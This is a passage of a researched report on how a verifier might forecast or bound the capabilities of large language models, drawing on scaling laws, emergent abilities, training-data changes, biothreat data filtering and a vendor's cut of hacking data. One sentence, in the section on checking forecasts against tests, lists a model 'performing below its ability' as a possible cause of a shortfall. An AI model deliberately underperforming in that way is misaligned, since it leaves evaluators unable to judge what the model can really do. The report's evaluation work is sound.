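Shrinking the ladder of small runs to 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute raised the error on MMLU from about 1% of the score to about 12%. Errors also grew overall when the full ladder was used to forecast a 32-billion-parameter model, which took about 220 times the ladder's compute, though they stayed within 3 points on some of the steadier tests.

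The ladder's ARC-Challenge forecasts were too low, as Meta's had been on the same test. Underestimating a model is more dangerous for a verifier than overestimating it, though a company planning a product would be pleased to see its model beat the forecast.

Bhagia and colleagues also had to choose the question format carefully. In their main experiments, they calculated the model's loss on each possible answer separately and counted the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. In the more familiar format, the model sees all the options and replies with a letter. Small models mostly guess in this format, so the ladder gave no useful signal. The 7-billion-parameter target also guessed until about step 70,000, then improved rapidly on every test at once. The 13-billion-parameter target did the same at about step 20,000. By the 6ND rule, both jumps came at roughly 1.2 to 1.3 × 10²²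 FLOP, more than twice the compute of all 16 ladder runs combined.

Bhagia and colleagues had to use checkpoints of the target models to forecast their MMLU scores in the letter format. These checkpoints came from as late as halfway through training for the smaller model and a quarter of the way through for the larger one. The forecasts were within half a point of the actual scores. When small models lack an ability, a few checkpoints of the large model may help a verifier more than any number of small runs.

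### Newer methods

Krajewski and colleagues forecast scores directly from compute. They fitted their formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on models up to 6.7 times larger. Over 12 tests, the average error was 2 points and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The direct formula's average error was about a third of the two-step logistic method's in their comparison.

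Bhagia and colleagues' single-step forecasts missed by more than 30 points, but differences in method help reconcile this with Krajewski and colleagues' result. Bhagia and colleagues fitted a formula with seven adjustable constants to 16 finished models, then extrapolated across a large gap in compute. Krajewski and colleagues used a formula with two constants, kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed, and extrapolated across a much smaller gap. Their result is good evidence that simple formulas work at close range, but weak evidence about a jump like Meta's.

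Multiple-choice questions are also a long way from the tasks that worry a verifier, in which a model has to produce something that works. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied maths problems that models solve by writing out an answer. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and fitted

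−log(pass rate) = E + A/C^α,

where the pass rate is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and E, A and α all depend on k. They then pretended not to know how the most expensive model had done, and tried to forecast it from cheaper and cheaper ones.

On GSM8K, the forecasts were reliable only if the fit included a model with at least about 1/100 of the target's compute, or about 1/30 for forecasts with 10,000 attempts per problem. Even then, forecasts of the single-attempt pass rate were typically off by around 10% of the rate's logarithm. If the forecast is 1%, an error of that size means the true rate could be as low as 0.6% or as high as 1.6%. OpenAI had extrapolated across a compute gap ten times larger on HumanEval, and Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that its sorting and selection of problems helped.

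Schaeffer and colleagues also tried replacing compute with the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution written in advance. On GSM8K, the constants of this curve hardly changed, even when the fit used only models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, one constant settled only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than those from compute. But the method could suit a verifier who holds a checkpoint, because the verifier needs only the probabilities the model assigns to a text and does not have to elicit a solution. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the link would hold for a model trained with this measure in mind.

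Hu and colleagues compared logistic curves with NeuNeu, a small network they trained on the histories of 144 other runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets. NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for the curves. Unlike OpenAI's and Meta's methods, NeuNeu uses a model's scores from the first fifth of training to predict the rest of the same run, so a verifier would have to test the unfinished model to use it.

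NeuNeu's advantage over logistic curves was largest on unfamiliar recipes. Hu and colleagues tested it on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and on a model with a partly different architecture, none of which had contributed to the training histories. Logistic curves did about four times worse on these models than on new runs of familiar ones. The evidence is limited to fairly small open models and to tests with fixed answer options.

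Hu and colleagues also found that NeuNeu's forecast ranges, which were meant to contain 80% of outcomes, contained 77.6%. That is close, but a verifier needs an upper limit that outcomes stay below 95% or 99% of the time, and good coverage by an 80% range does not establish that.

OpenAI and Meta did not publish errors for their HumanEval and ARC-Challenge forecasts, which were among those that extrapolated across the largest gaps in compute. The single-test forecasts with published errors covered a gap in compute of at most about 200 times.

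### How often the method fails

Most of these projects chose tests on which small models already showed some ability. Gadre and colleagues, for example, took their 17 tests from a list of 46, keeping those where at least one model of about 150 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined the full list and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tests, or 39%. On the rest, scores fell as models got better, rose and fell, stayed flat and then rose sharply, were too noisy to use, or showed no trend.

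The 39% figure is specific to the definition of predictability, the models and the tests that Lourie and colleagues used. They counted a test as predictable if its scores followed a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss, so a test that followed an S-shaped curve counted as a failure even though a logistic formula might have fit it. The models were also small, and many of the tests were too hard for them. But a verifier using small models to forecast a dangerous skill would face much the same problem.

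They also compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of another group that had used several of the same tests and training datasets. Some trends changed completely. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in the first set of results but followed a clean curve in the second. The two groups had used different numbers of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second set because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. For another test, the testing software had a faulty answer key.

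Even the text used to measure loss could change the conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on RedPajama with models trained on C4, using CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. The RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on web text, but the C4 models looked better when it was measured on computer code. A verifier would therefore need the developer's exact testing set-up as well as its scores.

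Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, identify a reason why multiple-choice scores in particular resist prediction. Whether a model gets a question right depends on the wrong answers too. In this invented example, two models give the correct answer the same probability:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer 1 | Wrong answer 2 | Wrong answer 3 | Result |
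|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | right |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | wrong |

Both have a loss of 1.20 on the correct answer, so a forecast based on that loss would be the same for each. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that researchers may also be able to find scaling laws for the wrong answers.

Bhagia and colleagues also tried a loss that takes the wrong answers into account. It improved the forecasts on several tests, including ARC-Easy, but on MMLU the forecast error grew from under 1 point to 9 or 10. This loss varied so little between models that small errors in predicting it led to large errors in the predicted score. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, accuracy rose from chance to 83% as the loss fell from 0.69 to 0.65.

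Newer papers argue that prediction works under the right conditions. According to Krajewski and colleagues, each test has a compute threshold below which fits are brittle, and scores become predictable above it if the data mix stays fixed. They therefore excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. This is a reasonable defence of forecasts for everyday tests, but it is little help to a verifier who wants a warning before any model crosses the threshold.

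Hu and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind the 39% result, now blame the simple formulas rather than the tests. NeuNeu's results support this view on most tests, although its predictions for BoolQ were still off by an average of 5.3 points. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss tracks ability across changes in size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stays the same.

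### From forecaster to verifier

A verifier could train its own ladder of small models if the developer handed over its code and data. Bhagia and colleagues' ladder used 1.3% of the compute of their larger target model. At that ratio, a ladder for Llama 3's flagship would take about 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 340,000 hours on a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second running at 40% of peak. A well-funded institute could afford this, but the developer would have to disclose some of its most valuable secrets.

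Without the training recipe, the verifier has to use curves from other developers' models, and Hu and colleagues found that logistic formulas did much worse in that case. The verifier also can't safely use small models to find out what one unusual ingredient does in a large one. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, extra training on maths problems near the end of the run raised an 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K result by 24% but made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model's.

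The choice of tasks is a bigger obstacle. The forecasters could set aside tests on which small models scored near zero, but a dangerous task is quite likely to be one of those. If a verifier gives each small model 100 attempts at breaking into a hardened server and every attempt fails, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Such data would fit both a curve that stays at zero and one that passes 50% at the target model's size. With 10,000 failures the limit drops to 0.03%, which rules out some of the possible curves. More attempts can reveal a weak ability in the small models, but not one that appears only in the large model.

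Average errors are a poor basis for an upper bound, even on ordinary tests. Bhagia and colleagues made 16 forecasts, covering eight tests on two models, and missed by about 4 points on average. Four of the forecasts were too low by 8 points or more. A verifier who added a 7-point safety margin to every forecast would still have underestimated at least a quarter of the true scores, even with full knowledge of the training recipe. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that they report average errors without calibrated ranges. Their forecasts, like those of Gadre and colleagues, cover only what a model can do at the end of pretraining.

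A verifier could make better use of a ladder of small runs by checking direct tests against its forecasts. If the small runs forecast a score of 70 on an ordinary exam, with a typical error of 4 points, and the large pretrained model scores 45, something has gone wrong. The test may be faulty, the training run may have been damaged, the records may describe a different model, or the model may be performing below its ability. The check doesn't require the small models to have shown any dangerous skill, so it works on the ordinary tests where forecasts are most accurate.

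## Experiments on abilities that appear suddenly

An upper bound inferred from smaller models is reliable only if no new ability appears abruptly between the largest model anyone has tested and the one in question. Such abrupt appearances, called emergence, can happen even while the loss curve stays smooth. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many of these jumps are real, and experiments have settled part of the argument.

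*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. The paper collects dozens of examples from published results. One is an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, in which models add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, in the model with 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models didn't jump until 10²³ FLOP. A verifier who applied LaMDA's threshold to GPT-3 would have set it about five times too high.

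A second example shows how a record of no improvement can mislead experts. Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design was the cause and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which did better than guessing with the same one-directional design. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training, about five times as much as the largest GPT-3 or Chinchilla model.

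### How many jumps come from the scoring

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in their 2023 paper that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, such as exact match, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. To test this, they took GPT-3's answers to two kinds of arithmetic problem and rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. The models improved smoothly with size on this score.

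They then went back to exact match and used a much larger set of problems. All the GPT-3 models, including the smallest, now scored above chance. The earlier tests had been too small to detect their weak ability.

More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had marked by hand in BIG-Bench appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grading, both all-or-nothing. This figure doesn't show how many jumps would disappear under other scoring methods, because Schaeffer and colleagues did not rescore the whole list. Besides the two arithmetic tasks, they showed new scores for four BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA had jumped. All four jumps disappeared when they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

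Schaeffer and colleagues produced apparent jumps in ability by choosing how to measure it. Small networks that compress and rebuild images improve steadily as they grow, but the ability seems to arrive suddenly if an image counts as rebuilt only when its error is below a chosen cutoff. However, they say they have not ruled out real emergence in language models.

### When all-or-nothing is the right measure

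Wei, the lead researcher on the 2022 paper, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no help even if it earns partial credit. The same is true of the abilities a verifier worries about, since an attack that fails at its last step does not get the attacker in, and a proof with one false step is invalid.

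Wei accepted that a smoother measure would be very valuable if it could predict the all-or-nothing score, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Bhagia and colleagues' ladder experiments have since provided such evidence for tests on which small models already show some ability. However, partial credit does not smooth every jump. Wei points out that when models transliterate from the phonetic alphabet, even their loss on the correct answer has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend.

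Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the sudden appearance of abilities to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply over a short period. A coach who measures jump height can predict success. But many real tasks require a long series of steps, and we may not know the steps until someone has solved the task, in which case there is no equivalent of jump height to measure. This is especially difficult for a verifier whose own AI is weaker than the developer's, since it needs to know the intermediate steps of a task such as a break-in before it can give partial credit.

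### A loss threshold shared by models of different sizes

Some jumps also remain when researchers change the metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all on the same mix of English and Chinese text with the same tokenizer. They plotted scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time scored about as well as a larger one with the same loss.

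On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the GSM8K maths problems in English and Chinese.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with the probability of the correct answer and with the Brier score, and the turning point remained. They also explain how the Brier score can improve smoothly without any learning. On a four-option question, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% gets an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), and a model that gives each option 25% gets 0.75. Neither does better than guessing, so a gradual improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 only means that the model has become less overconfident. They suspect that this explains the smooth curves on Schaeffer and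 colleagues' four BIG-Bench tasks, where by their reckoning only the largest model did better than guessing.

If models can't do a task until their loss falls below 2.2, a verifier can treat a recorded loss of 2.4 as evidence that a model can't do it. But the 2.2 figure applies only to the text and tokenizer used to measure it, and somebody has to find the threshold first. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens each. All of them scored close to chance on the four tests, so those runs alone would have given a verifier no sign of a threshold at 2.2.

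Hu and colleagues tried "broken" scaling laws, which let a curve switch from one trend to another, but these didn't remove the difficulty. Even when the researchers supplied the true loss, the predicted MMLU scores were off by 4.0 points on average, slightly worse than predictions from ordinary logistic curves.

### Fine-tuning a small model to foresee a jump

Training a model on the task also moves the threshold. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) turned this into a forecasting method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They took models that could only guess at a task and fine-tuned them on examples of it. The fine-tuned models began to succeed at a higher loss than untuned ones, so weaker models could now do the task. More examples moved the threshold further.

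They described a model's score as

score = B + A × max(T − L, 0),

where L is pretraining loss, B is the score before the ability appears, A sets how fast the score then rises, and T is the loss at the turning point. T depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, n:

T(n) = k(log n)^α + C.

The researchers fitted the constants to many fine-tuning runs, then reduced n to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This forecasts the loss at which a model will be able to do the task without fine-tuning.

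Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the formula only to checkpoints of the smallest model, which scored at or near chance, and forecast when the larger models would improve. They then removed the later checkpoints from the fit to see how early the method worked. The forecast's lead is the compute of the first model to show the ability divided by the compute of the best model in the fit.

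| Test | Longest successful lead, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These are the best results for each test. On GSM8K, a forecast made between two successful ones failed. Snell and colleagues used a generous standard, counting a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true turning point in loss. By the formula that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated, 0.1 is about the difference in loss between a 3-billion-parameter and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens each, or a factor of four in compute. This comparison is rough because the formula describes other text. Many of the forecasts were much closer than 0.1.

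Even a fourfold lead would not have been enough to forecast the largest PaLM model from the second largest, which used about one-eighth as much compute. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation for GPT-4, which covered only problems that small models could sometimes solve.

The researchers don't know why fine-tuning works. It may speed up a change that further pretraining would have caused, or it may draw out an ability the model already had. If the model already had the ability, the untuned model's failure was not good evidence of an upper bound on its abilities, because anyone with access to the weights and a few hundred examples could have got more out of it.

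### Chance differences between runs

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) show in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that the turning point, treated so far as a fixed property of a recipe, also depends on chance. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results split into two clusters, with some models solving most problems and others very few. Depending on the seeds, a plot of score against size could show steady progress or a sudden jump.

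The average over all seeds rose fairly smoothly because the share of successful runs grew gradually. Scaling studies usually train one model per size, so their results would show only a jump. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token of each answer.

They found a similar split in a real language model, Alibaba's half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Repeating its full training 80 times would have cost too much, so they reset the last layers in 80 copies and retrained each copy on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies scored near zero because they no longer gave valid answers, while others scored 25% or more. Loss on the MMLU questions also split into clusters, but training loss across the 80 copies had a smooth distribution with a single peak. A verifier could not have used training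 loss to tell which copies would pass. The experiment mostly tests relearning an answer format, which Zhao and colleagues consider the cause of sudden gains on MMLU, so it is weaker evidence about harder skills.

This means that a ladder of small runs needs more runs at each size. If one small run in ten acquires a dangerous ability, a verifier who trains a single model of that size has a 90% chance of missing it, and needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The rare successes are also an early warning. In the addition experiments, a few runs succeeded at sizes well below the one at which the typical run did.

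Chance also affects when an ability appears during a training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. The ability to do simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence, appeared at very different points from seed to seed, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. Larger models acquired it earlier on average.

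A finer metric would not have helped here, because the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so any gradual rise took less than 1% of training. Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to use. They copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it. This restored most of the missing performance, which showed that the earlier checkpoint already had most of what the task required when it failed the test.

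### Warning signs inside the model

A model's internals might give warning of a new ability even if its behaviour does not. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small two-layer models on an artificial language, varying only the random seed, and tried to predict when each would learn to continue repeated sequences. Earlier research had shown that this ability depends on a "previous-token head", which looks back one token and forms first. Howe set an alarm to trigger when such a head reached a certain strength.

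The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training up to that point. The alarms went off in almost exactly the same order as the models learned the skill. An alarm based on training loss ranked the models just as well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, when the jump had already begun. Early, partial improvement in the behaviour itself did not help predict when the ability would appear.

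Howe also measured false alarms, which most work on early warning neglects. In one set of runs, the training text contained no repetition, so the models could not learn the skill, and the alarm never went off. But in a second language, where looking back one token was useful for other reasons, the alarm went off in all ten runs where the models could not learn the skill. Requiring some improvement in behaviour at the same time removed those false alarms. The amount of warning also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate more than doubled it, but it was much steadier as a share of the time to the jump.

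These were tiny models learning a skill whose mechanism researchers already understood. Public checkpoints of real models show the same order of events, but they are too far apart to test the timing. In Pythia, the previous-token head was present after about 1 billion tokens, when the copying ability was almost absent. The ability was present by the next checkpoint examined, at about 2 billion tokens.

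### Which jumps a verifier could foresee

A finer metric is the easiest way for a verifier to get warning of a sudden ability, since it needs only the model's answers or probabilities. It should work when the task has a known correct answer and smaller models already get parts of it right, as in long arithmetic. The verifier should ask for scores on thousands of problems, with credit for each correct part, and compare them with the scores expected from guessing.

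A verifier can detect other jumps only by working with checkpoints. If a fourfold lead held for a run planned for 10²⁶ FLOP, which nobody has shown, the verifier could fine-tune a checkpoint from a quarter of the way through and learn whether the ability was likely to appear before the end. This would require the developer's weights, substantial computing power and worked examples of the dangerous task, which may be scarce and would be hazardous to keep. An internal alarm like Howe's requires frequent checkpoints and a known precursor. Breaking into a network probably draws on many mechanisms, which the verifier would first have to find.

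None of these experiments predicted an ability that a model family lacked at every size and then confirmed the prediction. Snell and colleagues attempted this for APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which even Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved only 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear at around 325 billion parameters, within a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a Llama 2 model of that size, so the prediction remains untested. Snell and colleagues also knew which ability to look for and had training examples for it. A verifier who has neither can't use a smooth training record to set an upper limit on what the next, much larger model will do. Limiting how much compute each new model may add before the next round of testing would reduce the risk of missing a new ability, though PaLM's success on Word in Context came within a fivefold increase in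 compute.

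## Experiments that change the training data

Most of the forecasts described so far assume that the small models and the large one train on the same text, but a developer can change the text without using more compute. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same architecture and the same data sources, including web pages, code and mathematics, and varied only the share of each source. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench, so no single curve from compute to score could fit both.

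### Data against architecture

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to study which training choices most affect the relation between a model's loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the training data shifted this relation a lot. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture shifted it a little, and changing the model's size or the learning rate schedule hardly shifted it at all.

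The table shows some of the results for models with about 420 million parameters, each trained on roughly 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer, the usual design for language models. Mamba keeps a running summary of the text so far instead of using attention heads. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and the version of the Pile used here leaves out copyrighted text.

| Training text | Architecture | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on MMLU answers | Loss on HellaSwag answers |
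|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 4.46 | 3.26 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 4.51 | 3.23 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 5.04 | 2.94 |

The models trained on the Pile and on C4 have almost the same loss on educational web pages, but the Pile models do much better on MMLU and the C4 models do better on HellaSwag. A verifier who saw only that loss would think the models equally capable and miss these differences.

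Even cleaning the data can matter. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the Pile fell on a slightly different curve from models trained on a copy with duplicate documents removed. A data list that names only the collections would not show whether duplicates had been removed.

### Equal loss on the same data

Loss predicts test scores much better when models are trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* checks this result, from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, on models with 4 million to 268 million parameters, all trained on FineWeb-Edu. The models varied in size, length of training and, in some experiments, architecture. On each of several multiple-choice tests, models with the same loss had similar scores. The curve relating loss to score was sometimes irregular, and on some tests it did not rise steadily as loss fell, but the models shared it.

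This suggests a way to get an upper bound by comparison. Suppose a verifier has tested one model thoroughly, and the developer then trains a second model on the same data with a new architecture. If the second model's loss is no lower, its abilities before post-training should be similar to the first model's, and the verifier doesn't need to know the shape of any curve. But developers often change their data between models, as Meta did between Llama 2 and Llama 3, and *Small-Scale Experiments* states that changing the data breaks the link between loss and ability.

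"Similar" is also a fairly loose description. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results, the Llama and Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu both had a loss of 2.90 on that text, but their losses on the correct answers to ARC-Easy were 5.73 and 5.27. That gap is much smaller than the gaps on MMLU caused by changing the training data, but it is large enough to matter where a score depends steeply on loss. The evidence also comes mostly from models far smaller than those a verifier would worry about.

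A verifier who trains small models on the developer's data has to tune them carefully. *Small-Scale Experiments* varied settings such as the learning rate and the batch size (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments). No scaling law was visible with 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size. It appeared with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings. The share of combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

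### Predicting one loss from another

When the data does change, a verifier may still be able to convert a loss from one dataset to another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six datasets, some all code and others with almost none. They paired models that had the same number of parameters and training tokens but different data, and found that the two losses followed

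L₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁.

L₀ is the first model's loss on its own kind of text, and L₁ is the second model's loss on its own. E₀ and E₁ are the lowest losses that scaling laws predict for the two datasets, and K and κ are fitted constants. For example, with the invented values E₀ = 1.8, E₁ = 0.8, K = 0.6 and κ = 1.1, if L₀ falls from 2.8 to 2.3, L₁ should fall from 1.40 to 1.08.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the formula on models that used about 20 times as much compute as the largest in the fit, and report that it extrapolated well. Across pairs of datasets, κ ranged only from 0.88 to 1.13, but fixing it at 1 made the extrapolations substantially worse. E₁ is probably the main source of error for larger models, because any mistake in it carries over almost entirely into the prediction as L₀ approaches its floor. Such floors are hard to estimate, as the competing fits to Hoffmann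 and colleagues' runs showed, and *Small-Scale Experiments* found that estimates from separate samples of small runs varied widely.

A data-mixing law deals with the more common case in which a developer keeps its sources but changes their shares. It predicts the loss on one kind of text from the share r of each source in the training data, usually in the form

L = c + k × exp(t₁r₁ + t₂r₂ + …).

Researchers fit c, k and the t values to small runs with different mixes. A negative t means more of that source lowers the loss. Suppose c and k are both 1, code has t = −4 and the other sources have t = 0. Raising the share of code from 10% to 20% then lowers the loss on code from 1.67 to 1.45. With such a law, a verifier who knows the shares could estimate how much a developer has favoured one subject. But the law predicts a loss, which the verifier would still have to convert into an estimate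 of skill.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also measured how well models trained on one dataset predict text from another. For models trained on English with little or no code, loss on code fell more and more slowly as loss on English improved, and the fitted curves level off at a floor well above the loss that training on code would reach. This implies that no amount of extra compute would make up for the missing code, which is close to what a verifier wants to learn from a data list. However, the floor is an extrapolation, and it applies to average loss over a whole field, so it may be a poor guide to one narrow skill.

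### Giving some tokens more weight

Ge and colleagues tried to make loss more informative about particular skills. Their method weights each token in a sample text, computes the weighted average loss, and converts it into a predicted test score using an S-shaped curve. A small language model with a new final layer assigns the weights. They adjusted that layer and the curve together until the predictions matched the known scores of smaller models, then predicted the scores of larger ones.

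Ge and colleagues used 550 short examples and more than 50 open models, including chat versions, from several developers. The table gives typical errors in percentage points, calculated as the square roots of the mean squared errors they report.

| Test | Weighted tokens | All tokens equal |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 |
| BBH | 4.8 | 24.1 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 |
| C-Eval | 6.1 | 16.3 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 |

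Weighting helped greatly on every test here except HellaSwag, where it did slightly worse. For BBH, the heaviest weights went to tokens that require reasoning. In one example, people keep swapping coloured balls, and a model can predict who holds which ball only by tracking the swaps.

The method also worked on Ge and colleagues' own two series with different data mixes, with a typical error of about 1 point. This was an easier task because the fit included checkpoints from the first 50,000 steps of both series.

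This method, like Schaeffer and colleagues' method for worked solutions, needs only the probabilities that a checkpoint gives to a fixed text. But it can't learn the weights for a dangerous task if every tested model scores zero on it.

### Removing biological-threat text

A verifier might hope to use a data list to argue that a model can't have learned what was not in its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on the subject.

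The filter had two stages. The first flagged any training document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from about 24,000 scientific documents on risky biology. The second used a small language model to identify which flagged documents were actually about the subject. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a final part with more specialised text. The full filter took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

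To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained the unfiltered model until it scored 50%. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so that result is weak evidence that the model knows the biology. They therefore excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and wrote a second version of the test in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others.

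The filtered models did no better than guessing on the second version. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on ordinary multiple-choice questions, though some safeguards added after training lowered scores further. The filter had no noticeable effect on general knowledge or common sense.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the risky documents. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected only by safeguards added later. Hidden knowledge usually returns after a little training, so this is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge and were not merely failing to show it.

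But 305 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of what the models saw in their original training, and each attack took about 17 hours on two AI chips. A state or a company could easily do much more. An upper bound on capabilities based on missing data therefore also needs a limit on later training, and nobody can enforce that limit once the weights are public.

Missing knowledge is also easy to supply in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions, and the filtered models did well when each question came with a summary of the relevant paper. A safeguard that disrupts how the model processes harmful text prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training followed by questions with the papers supplied.

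### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried something similar on a much larger model in October 2026, with far weaker results. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity data from the training text and reinforcement-learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general coding. It did so because it planned to publish the model's weights.

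Moonshot measured the effect on an in-house test. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the tasks, which involve recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

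| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released, without the hacking material | 81.0% |
| K3.1 Pro trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. A verifier who found nothing on hacking in the new training data might have badly underestimated the model by concluding that it was no better at hacking than K3.

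Several things could explain why the cuts had so little effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with substantially more post-training, so the cuts couldn't remove anything K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data from the start. The filter may also have missed some material.

WMDP-Bio also mostly tests facts, which a developer can remove along with the documents that state them, while breaking into software depends heavily on understanding how programs work, which Moonshot deliberately kept. According to Maier, the company saw hacking ability rise steadily as post-training grew, and traced the rise to security content in general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining 81% came from ordinary programming practice, whose effects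 should be grouped with those of reinforcement learning in general.

### What a data list leaves out

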